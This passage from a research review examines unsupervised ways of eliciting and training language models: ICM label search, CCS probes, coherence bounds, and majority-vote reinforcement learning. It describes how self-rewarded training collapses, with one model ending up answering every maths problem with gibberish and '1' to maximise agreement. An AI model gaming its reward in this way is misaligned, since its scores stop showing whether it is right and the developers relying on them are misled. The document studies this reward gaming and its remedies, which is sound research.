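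Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks a claim, preferring those with logical links to claims it has already labeled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent way of labeling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
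4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T decreases during the search.

The last step lets the search escape poor labelings early on. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a drop of 2 points with 82% probability at the start and about 21% after 1,000 steps. It can also revisit claims and correct their labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

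Mutual predictability has a degenerate solution in which every claim gets the same label. Suppose the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.99 when they are all "true", and 0.90 when they are all correct. The log probabilities sum to −1.0 and −10.5. With α = 50, the initial value Wen and colleagues use, the uniform labels score about 477 points higher. If the claims form 50 pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", the uniform labels contain 50 contradictions, which subtract at most 100 points even if each counts twice. The penalty alone would then be too weak to rule out the uniform labels. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their method repairs them directly.

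Without the logical rules, the search nearly always ended in uniform labels on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to users' requests, but rarely did on TruthfulQA. The rule for TruthfulQA, that two different answers to a question can't both be true, would not have prevented uniform labels anyway, because labeling every answer false satisfies it. Something else must keep the search away from uniform labels there. Perhaps, given a few examples, the model can identify true answers more easily than helpful ones.

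Wen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The table gives the percentage of test items each model got right. The last column gives the accuracy of the best CCS probe, again using the more accurate of its two readings.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
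| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Gender of a blog's author | 79.7 | 80.5 | | 77.0 | |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on all three tasks that had them. On the blogs it did much better than people, who were right only 60% of the time. For Alpaca, the "correct" label is the majority view of four human raters, while the human training labels came from one rater per item, so the result shows that ICM predicted human opinion better than noisy labels did.

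Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model trained on ICM's labels. As scored by another Anthropic reward model, it matched an assistant trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Among the Sonnet reward models themselves, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. On two of the hardest test sets, it reached 66% while most of the others were close to guessing. Searching for coherence therefore added least on some of the difficult judgments that researchers want it for.

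ICM fails completely when the researcher wants labels for a concept that the model has no reason to use. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. No method without labels could have done well, because nothing in the task revealed the preference. But ICM would still have returned a set of labels, and its score would not have shown that they reflected a different preference.

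Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested simpler methods on ICM's datasets to see which parts of ICM matter. One was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which a model labels some claims, then relabels them several times using its previous labels as examples. According to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, this produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. ICM's elaborate search may matter less than letting the model see many of its own labels at once.

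### Stress tests on less convenient data

Mutual predictability answers only part of Farquhar and colleagues' objection, which Wen and colleagues argue it overcomes. It rules out most arbitrary labelings, because a model can't predict random labels from one another. But labels that depend on a planted feature, such as a word in the text or a character's opinion, are easy to predict, so the search could still choose them.

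Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, CCS, PCA, several combinations, and probes trained on labeled easy questions and intended to generalize to harder ones, but they didn't run ICM. When they randomly marked one solution in each pair of mathematics solutions as having a character's approval, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that the methods find the most prominent feature.

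They also used public claims, including politicians', from a fact-checking website that labels accuracy and political leaning separately. When the methods were used to identify accurate claims, all except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy, even though nobody had planted that feature. Probes trained on easy questions had the same problem, although they learned from correct labels rather than coherence. Prominent rival features are therefore a general problem when extracting a concept from a model, and consistency checks don't solve it.

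Most earlier tests also used equal numbers of true and false examples. For a security task, Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, as they might be in practice. They measured how often a randomly chosen safe sequence scored higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. None of the methods that relied on coherence exceeded 75%, where guessing gives 50%. CCS and PCA did significantly worse than usual when trained only on correct mathematics solutions. This is expected, because if every claim is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages should also remove the information about truth. Surprisingly, both methods did as well as usual when trained only on incorrect solutions.

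In their remaining test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. The methods spread their scores almost as widely on the value judgments as on the mathematics, even when a method separated right solutions from wrong ones well. CCS has a term that penalizes indecision, but methods without one were overconfident too. They also tried cluster normalization in a smaller set of experiments, and it did not change their overall conclusions.

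### Coherence under a pretrained model's prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* why searching for coherence works as often as it does. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, computed one answer at a time given the earlier answers. ICM's score is similar, but the model sees all the other answers each time. The negative of their coherence measure is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's predictions, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

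A preference for short descriptions is a standard form of regularization, a way of preventing a learner from fitting the accidents of a small set of examples. Suppose someone has N labeled examples and picks the set of answers that best combines agreement with those labels and a short description. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of correct answers is at least

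1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N],

where G is twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers, plus 1.44. If the correct answers take 100 bits, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80% at δ = 0.05. If the model finds the correct answers more surprising and they take 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to 37%.

The benefit depends on the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it is given the task. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that the best prior for a guarantee of this kind is the one closest, in KL divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior. They add that maximizing a lower bound on accuracy is not the same as maximizing accuracy, and that they have not compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

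The formula also guarantees nothing when N is zero, which is when people use ICM. For that case, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. The argument treats the pretrained model as having already learned from the labeled examples, so coherence under its prior reflects them.

Even with a perfect prior, the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate. They are the most likely to all be right, but another set of answers can have more right on average. In one example, a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Otherwise, they use mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, and each of these four combinations has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, and it gets an average of 0.6 answers right. Mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries gets an average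 of 0.7 right, because each answer is correct with probability 0.35.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that such theories contradict the pretraining data and so start with low coherence. This reply is good where most text is right, and ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA suggests that it can hold even for popular misconceptions. It is weaker where most text is wrong or a prompt makes someone's opinions relevant, because a pretrained model approximates the process that generates text, while the theorem requires an approximation of the process that generates correct answers.

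In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics questions in light of its other answers. Average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but this figure is partly luck because it takes the highest of about 40 noisy scores, and identifying the best round requires the correct answers. Preliminary runs had occasionally collapsed into a narrow set of answers, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to pushing coherence too far at the expense of performance. They made this less common by drawing half of the new answers without reference to the current ones.

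### Rival structures and degenerate optima

The failures with Banana, Alice and the poems about the sun are causal. A probe that tracks truth will give consistent answers, but so will a probe that tracks a random word, so lowering the loss doesn't favor truth. These failures don't depend on how much the search optimizes, so stopping it early or running it longer would not turn a probe for Alice's opinion into a probe for the review's sentiment.

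Uniform labels are an extremal failure. Among mixed labelings, those that the model finds more predictable also tend to be more accurate, which is why ICM works. Giving every example the same label is more predictable still, but on a balanced dataset it is right only half the time. Reinforcement learning can similarly teach a model to give one constant answer. A rule that excludes the degenerate solution can fix this kind of failure, as the ban on contradictions did for Alpaca. The collapsed runs that Qiu and colleagues describe are probably extremal too, since less aggressive sampling made them rarer.

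A few correct labels can help with some causal failures. On a balanced set of questions, a feature unrelated to truth would match ten independently chosen labels only once in 1,024 times. But the labels have to come from questions that people can answer, and on those questions their beliefs match the truth. No number of such labels would separate a probe for truth from a probe for human belief, or from one for what a particular assessor would believe.

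## Training runs that reward agreement until accuracy falls

A search gives researchers one probe or one set of labels to grade, but they can grade a model throughout training and see how accuracy changes as the pressure for consistency builds. In many runs that reward agreement, accuracy first rises about as fast as it would if the model were trained with correct answers, then falls while agreement keeps rising.

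### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues applied their method, Self-Rewarded Training, mainly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics. Each step used 16 problems, with the 32 samples per problem and majority-vote reward described earlier. They added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. For comparison, they also trained the model with a gold reward.

They ran the method separately on three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a training website for mathematics competitions. They measured accuracy on problems outside these sets, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC competition.

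At its peak, the method roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on these tests, whichever set it trained on. It matched the gold reward on MATH and the AIME problems. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the gold reward. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the level the gold reward eventually reached, then fell while the gold-reward run kept improving slowly. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the problems.

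The AIME run is weaker evidence of stability than it seems because it lasted only about 570 steps (ten passes through 919 problems, at 16 problems per step). By that step, accuracy on DAPO had peaked or was about to.

The collapse on DAPO was sudden. The average reward jumped, KL divergence from the base model rose sharply, and accuracy dropped at about the same time. After 1,200 steps, the model was responding to every problem with some incoherent text and then the answer 1, which earns the full reward because the reward is for agreement. Its reply to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and a boxed 1.

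Amplifying the model's initial answers can't explain this, because a model that answers 1 to everything has also abandoned the majority answers that were right. One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice. Training on earlier problems must therefore have changed its answers to later ones.

### The same curve in other runs

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on answers that a program can check.) On DAPO, majority voting matched or beat the gold reward at first, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

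The study also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words. Nearly all the settings it tried eventually made the model worse, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with confidence. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

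In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting collapsed on both MATH and a version of DAPO with about 14,100 problems. During training, the share of majority answers that were correct rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero. In one example, the trained model simplified a fraction correctly, worked out that the requested sum was 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The model could apparently still solve that problem and got only the final answer wrong. The incoherent text in Shafayat and colleagues' run suggests broader damage.

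Accuracy can also level off without falling. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The share of samples agreeing with the majority rose much faster than under a gold reward and soon reached its limit. Accuracy stopped improving shortly afterwards, around step 125. In the main results, majority-vote training raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for a model trained on the correct answers to the same problems.

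The table compares runs that used a majority-vote reward.

| Source | Model | Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 from DAPO | peaks at steps 400–600, then falls |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 from MATH | falls after more than two passes |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 17,398 from DAPO | rises, then falls |
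| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | about 14,100 from DAPO | rises, then falls |
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | about 17,000 from DAPO | falls around step 1,000 with the most stable settings |
| *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 40 from AMC 2023 | rises and stays up |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 from AIME 2024 | levels off around step 125 |

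Step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable, because a step covered 16 problems in some runs and 64 or 128 in others. The 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO, but it is far smaller than a frontier model.

### Training on the test itself

The two runs in the table whose accuracy didn't fall used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. TTRL trains a model with the majority-vote reward on the same problems it is tested on, without using the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues also tried this on AIME 2024 and saw no collapse.

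They offer a plausible explanation. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, every reward equals the average and the problem no longer changes the model. With 30 problems, this soon happens on nearly all of them, and training effectively stops. A large set keeps providing new problems on which the solutions disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

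TTRL can make a model's single answers more accurate than its majority vote was before training, so it can do more than make the model commit to its usual answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that a majority vote among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% before training, while single answers scored 68.1% afterward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the scores were 37.3% and 48.9%. The paper lists these as AIME 2024 scores, but they look too high for that exam and may belong to AMC. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL brought Qwen2.5-7B to 22% on AIME 2024 and 52% on AMC.

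Whichever test it was, the gain is larger than the question-by-question model of majority voting can explain, because under that model training can't beat the original majority vote. Training on some problems must have helped with others, so the influence between problems that spreads a stock answer can also spread better reasoning. But Shafayat and colleagues found smaller benefits when they compared majority votes before and after training. Much of the advantage over single answers from the original model therefore comes from learning to give the majority answer on the first try.

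Training on wrong majority answers can still improve accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes training on 32 DAPO problems, selected because the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers were all still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved, perhaps because the effects of the wrong votes largely cancelled out.

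### What moves the turning point

Whether accuracy falls depends heavily on the number of training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and hardly more than once in the largest, so repetition doesn't cause the collapse. After 600 steps, KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The study's explanation is that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior, while a larger set pushes it toward a rule that applies to every problem.

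Problem difficulty also affects whether accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes. Accuracy reached about the same level as training on the full set with a gold reward. They could identify the easy problems by how often the base model was right or, without reference answers, by how often its samples agreed. The same subset also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base.

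Switching to a stock answer can raise the reward by at most 0.1 for a model that already agrees with itself on 90% of samples, but by up to 0.6 for a model at 40%. On hard problems, the stock answer may also be much easier to learn than a correct solution. But three passes through a third of DAPO take no more steps than one pass through all of it, and Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training could still end in collapse.

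The starting model also makes a large difference. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed on DAPO by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples of worked reasoning, did not decline this way. Greater size did not help in these experiments, where Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base. The study suggests that models last longer when their confidence better predicts correctness, and that larger models may adapt faster to errors in the reward.

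Taking more samples per problem makes the vote more reliable, but it also made the collapse come sooner. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it completed a full pass through the data, about 270 steps, without collapsing. The run with 32 samples had trained on up to 11,500 problems when it collapsed. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, also with 32 samples, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the timing of the two runs is closer than their step counts suggest.

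Updating the model more often has a similar effect. By default, each training step collected solutions to 64 problems and made one update. With a separate update for each problem, the model collapsed within 20 steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* attributes this to outdated rewards, since the model changes between the vote and the later updates. But 20 steps with 64 updates each is 1,280 updates, and the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so much of the difference may come from the number of updates alone.

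A stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose samples normally agree 60% of the time, and the model could switch to a stock reply that it originally gave once in 500 million responses. Always giving that reply would raise the average reward by 0.4. The KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 500 million, or about 20. The penalty would therefore be 0.1 at a coefficient of 0.005 and 0.02 at Shafayat and colleagues' 0.001, both less than the gain in reward. The penalty would exceed the gain only if the coefficient were above 0.02. A penalty that strong might also prevent useful changes, and a developer doesn't know in advance which stock reply the model will find or how rare it was originally.

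### Ways to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to find the step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same step, so this small set was enough. But early stopping can only preserve the best accuracy of the run, which on DAPO was well below what training with the gold reward achieved. It also requires correct answers to problems similar to those that matter, which a developer training a model beyond human ability might not have.

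A developer without correct answers to check against could watch for a jump in reward or KL divergence. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the jump coincided with the collapse, so it might have come too late to prevent damage, but a developer who had saved earlier versions of the model could return to one. High reward alone would also give false alarms, since the runs on small sets reached nearly full agreement and stayed accurate. A more specific warning sign would be the same final answer appearing across many unrelated problems. Checking for this would detect a stock answer, but not a different wrong answer to each problem.

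Fixing the targets before training removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the base model once and rewarded agreement with those answers throughout training. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only where the base model's majority answer was 1. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of Self-Rewarded Training. But wrong targets stay wrong even after the model has learned enough to correct them.

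Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, used fixed targets with a larger model, a 33-billion-parameter video generator. The model solved visual tasks by generating videos, such as one of an agent moving through a maze. Ni and colleagues first trained it on answers that at least nine of ten videos agreed on. They then collected new consensus answers from the improved model and rewarded agreement with them. They kept these answers fixed because a model rewarded for agreeing with its current outputs can settle on consistent but wrong ones, such as blank masks when the task is to mark an object in an image.

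The share of single maze attempts that were valid rose from 59.1% to 66.1% after the first stage and to 95.6% after the second. On a task of finding an object or recognizing that it was absent, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 78.2% and then to 99.1%. These gains are much larger than those in most of the mathematics runs, but the starting consensus was also very good. Before any training, a vote among ten videos was right on 82.2% of the mazes and 98.7% of the searches.

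Zhang and colleagues let the targets improve slowly. The targets are the majority answers of a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the trained model's. At first, each step moves the teacher's parameters about 1% of the way toward the trained model's, and this share shrinks during training. The accuracy of the teacher's majority answers rose steadily, while that of a frozen teacher's stayed nearly flat.

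They also tested a method that rewords each question and uses the majority answer to one version as the target for the other. It remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Rewording does little to prevent a stock answer, because a model that always answers 0 gives the same answer to both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO with different targets.

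| Training target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| current model's majority answer | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| majority answer to the reworded question | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| frozen teacher's majority answer | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| slowly updated teacher's majority answer | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
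| correct answer | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slowly updated teacher did best among the methods that trained without correct answers, but training with correct answers still did much better on the two competitions. The scores for training on the current model's majority answer are far too high for a collapsed model, so they were presumably measured before the collapse. If so, the comparison understates how much the teacher helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training.

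The teacher's stability may not last in longer runs. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the starting model accounts for about 23% of the teacher's parameters after 300 steps, but would account for less than 1% if the schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps. The teacher would consist almost entirely of recent versions of the trained model, so if that model began giving a stock answer, the teacher could begin giving it too.

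Yang and colleagues try to preserve disagreement directly by giving much less weight to problems whose samples contain very few distinct answers. With 32 samples, the limit is three. Together with a more careful voting method, this raised accuracy from TTRL's 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024, and from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC. The penalty slows the move toward agreement, but it applies whether the model has solved a problem or settled on a wrong answer.

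*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes recording the training step at which a model collapses, defined as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the gold reward less than 1% of the time. Among seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers, so a short run could help developers choose a starting model. The measure requires the gold reward, although the study presents it as needing no correct answers. It would also come too late to serve as a warning, because by then almost every rewarded solution is wrong.

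The study's preferred long-term solution is to replace agreement with a reward that is easier to verify. In one experiment, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked their own arithmetic. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200 but recovered, and the models kept improving. However, Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. This approach is most promising where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which isn't the case for many of the questions where consistency scores are attractive.

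### Extremal, causal or just noise

Regressional failure could explain why majority voting on DAPO peaked below the gold reward, since noisy targets should produce smaller gains. It can't explain the later fall in accuracy, because ordinary noise shrinks the gain without reversing it. The plateau that Yang and colleagues reported doesn't require any change in the relation between agreement and accuracy either, because the reward can't raise agreement any further once it reaches its limit.

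The fall in accuracy after the peak looks like extremal failure. Higher agreement goes with higher accuracy over most of the run, but the relation reverses near maximum agreement. Reward and KL divergence also jump suddenly and together, which suggests that the model switched to a different kind of response, as in the version of extremal Goodhart where the relation itself changes at some point. If the model had only become a little too confident in its usual answers, both would probably have drifted gradually.

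But the jump doesn't rule out a causal explanation. A stock answer raises agreement and also moves the model far from its starting point, so both measures would rise together under either explanation. A very high agreement score also doesn't always mean low accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached nearly full agreement on 32 problems and remained accurate, so the way the model reached that score matters.

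The best evidence for a causal failure comes from fixing the targets. Shafayat and colleagues kept the same starting model and majority rule but fixed the answers the model had to match, so the model could no longer change them. Training then became stable. With a live vote, a model can earn more reward either by giving the majority answer more often or by changing what the majority answer is. Fixed targets block the second way, which resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher who changes the test scores.

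The collapse is therefore most likely a causal failure whose timing depends on the amount of optimization. But fixed targets also remove most of the reward for extreme agreement across problems, so the experiment doesn't fully separate causal from extremal failure. Separating them would require the comparison suggested earlier, with models that agree with themselves just as often but were not trained to.

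Training made rewarded responses more common, which is enough to produce a stock answer without adversarial Goodhart. Several of these papers call the collapse "reward hacking", which can suggest that the model was an opponent, but none of the runs shows that it had a goal of its own.

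## Gradient measurements: when wrong majority answers cancel out

Before a majority-vote run collapses, it can nearly match training on correct answers, even when most of its labels are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems for which its majority answer was right only about a third of the time. After 20 steps, its single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points. The same model trained with a gold reward gained 26.2 points.

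As in test-time reinforcement learning, training on some questions also improved the answers to others. Nearly all of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems were absent from the training set. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training and right on 13 of those 66 (20%) afterward. Drawing fresh samples from an unchanged model would correct about 7%. Of the 68 problems the model had right before training, only three became wrong.

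### One update, many questions

At each training step, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each question in the batch, which is a direction in which to change the model's parameters. For each response to the question, it takes the change that would make that response more probable and multiplies it by the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question. Adding up the results gives the question's gradient. The algorithm then sums the gradients of all the questions and updates the model once.

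The gold and majority-vote rewards are identical when the majority answer is right, so their updates differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. For a single question, the difference can be large. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proves that the further a question's estimated advantages are from the true ones, the lower the limit on how well its two gradients can agree. Wilson and colleagues measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 for single questions.

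However, a question's own gradient has little effect on what the model learns about that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a tabular policy, the ratio would be infinite. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter model included 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the whole update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

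A wrong majority answer also does limited damage because many responses can still get the correct reward. Suppose that of 16 responses, five give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and nine give other wrong answers. The majority-vote reward is wrong for the first seven but correctly gives the other nine nothing. On the questions that Wilson and colleagues used for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the reward was wrong for only 7.5% of responses.

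### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

majority-vote update = (1 − s) × gold update + E.

The shrinkage, s, is the share of the gold update that is missing from the majority-vote update. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage below 1 acts much like a lower learning rate, but if s is above 1, the update points away from accuracy. Misdirection moves the model sideways, into changes that training on the correct answers wouldn't make.

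The size of E depends on how closely the errors align. A hundred errors of length 1 in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, because they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 100. The sum of unaligned errors grows with the square root of their number, while the sum of errors with a common component eventually grows in proportion to the number itself.

Let B be the number of questions in the update and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let k be the typical length of an error on one question relative to a gold gradient. The alignment of a set of gradients is roughly their average cosine over all pairs. If the errors have alignment ρₑ and the gold gradients have alignment ρ, then

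R² = εk² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ].

If ρₑ is zero, R approaches zero as B grows, even if most labels are wrong. If ρₑ is positive, R approaches εk√(ρₑ/ρ), and a larger batch can't lower it further. The table gives R when half of the majority answers are wrong, k is 1 and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Questions per update | Unaligned errors | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients |
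|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With 16 questions, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. With 4,096 questions, misdirection turns the update by about 4° if the errors are unaligned and 27° if they are aligned, assuming no shrinkage.

### Flipping 30% of the rewards

Random mistakes are the simplest kind of unaligned error. Suppose we flip each response's gold reward with a probability of 30%. A right response then gets 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.4. If 4 of 16 responses are right, their advantages are normally 0.75 and those of the wrong responses −0.25. After the flips, the expected advantages are 0.3 and −0.1. Every expected advantage is 40% of the original, so the expected update is 40% as long and points in the same direction.

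With a flip probability of q, the expected update is 1 − 2q times the gold update, so it is zero when q is 50% and reverses above that. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold from the rate at which right answers earn the reward minus the rate at which wrong answers do, which here is 0.7 − 0.3. Noise slows learning if this difference is positive, and wrong answers take over if it is negative.

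Noise still harms training, even when the expected update points in the right direction. The flips add random variation to each update, which a small batch won't average out. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that corrupted rewards weaken the learning signal and lead training to a strictly worse final policy.

### What five models showed

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each response and reweighted the same gradients for every reward. They did this for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any majority-vote training.

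Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. When Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and compared the gold updates from each, the cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. These cosines are the natural benchmark for majority voting. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.842 between two gold updates, 0.831 between two majority-vote updates, and 0.834 between a gold update and a majority-vote update. Dividing the last figure by the square root of the product of the other two gives 0.997, an estimate of the cosine between gold and majority-vote updates with unlimited questions.

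This corrected cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models, and every 95% interval included 1. The estimate can exceed 1, although the true cosine can't. The intervals don't rule out some misdirection. The narrowest extends down to 0.988, an angle of about 9°, and the widest to 0.921, about 23°.

The errors on individual questions also appeared unaligned. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with a right majority and 0.007 on those with a wrong one. For the errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a completely random reward. An average cosine of 0.022 is small, but it makes the sum of 256 gradients of length 1 about 41 units long, compared with 16 if they were unaligned.

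Wilson and colleagues then compared random flips with flips that followed the same rule on every question. Under this rule, the longest right responses lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it. The table shows the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
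| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 20%, random mistakes left the gradient's direction intact, while the same number of mistakes from a shared rule turned it by 73°. At 31%, the shared rule pushed the model slightly away from accuracy. The random result at 30% is too noisy for a reliable interval.

Whether a model's own labels can replace correct ones depends on how aligned their errors are and on the direction those errors share. Wilson and colleagues conclude that it depends on alignment, not frequency, which is almost right but leaves out direction. Aligned errors do little harm if they point the same way as the gold update. A learned reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the shared rule's 0.043 at 20%, yet its cosine with the gold update was 0.98. Rewarding response length gave less aligned errors, at 0.014, but a cosine of −0.42.

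The main measurements also leave out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because their gold gradient is zero. Majority voting can still produce a nonzero gradient on a question the model never gets right. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 questions for the 4-billion-parameter model, the corrected cosine hardly changed, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Averaging out the errors therefore takes a larger batch when many questions are too hard for the model.

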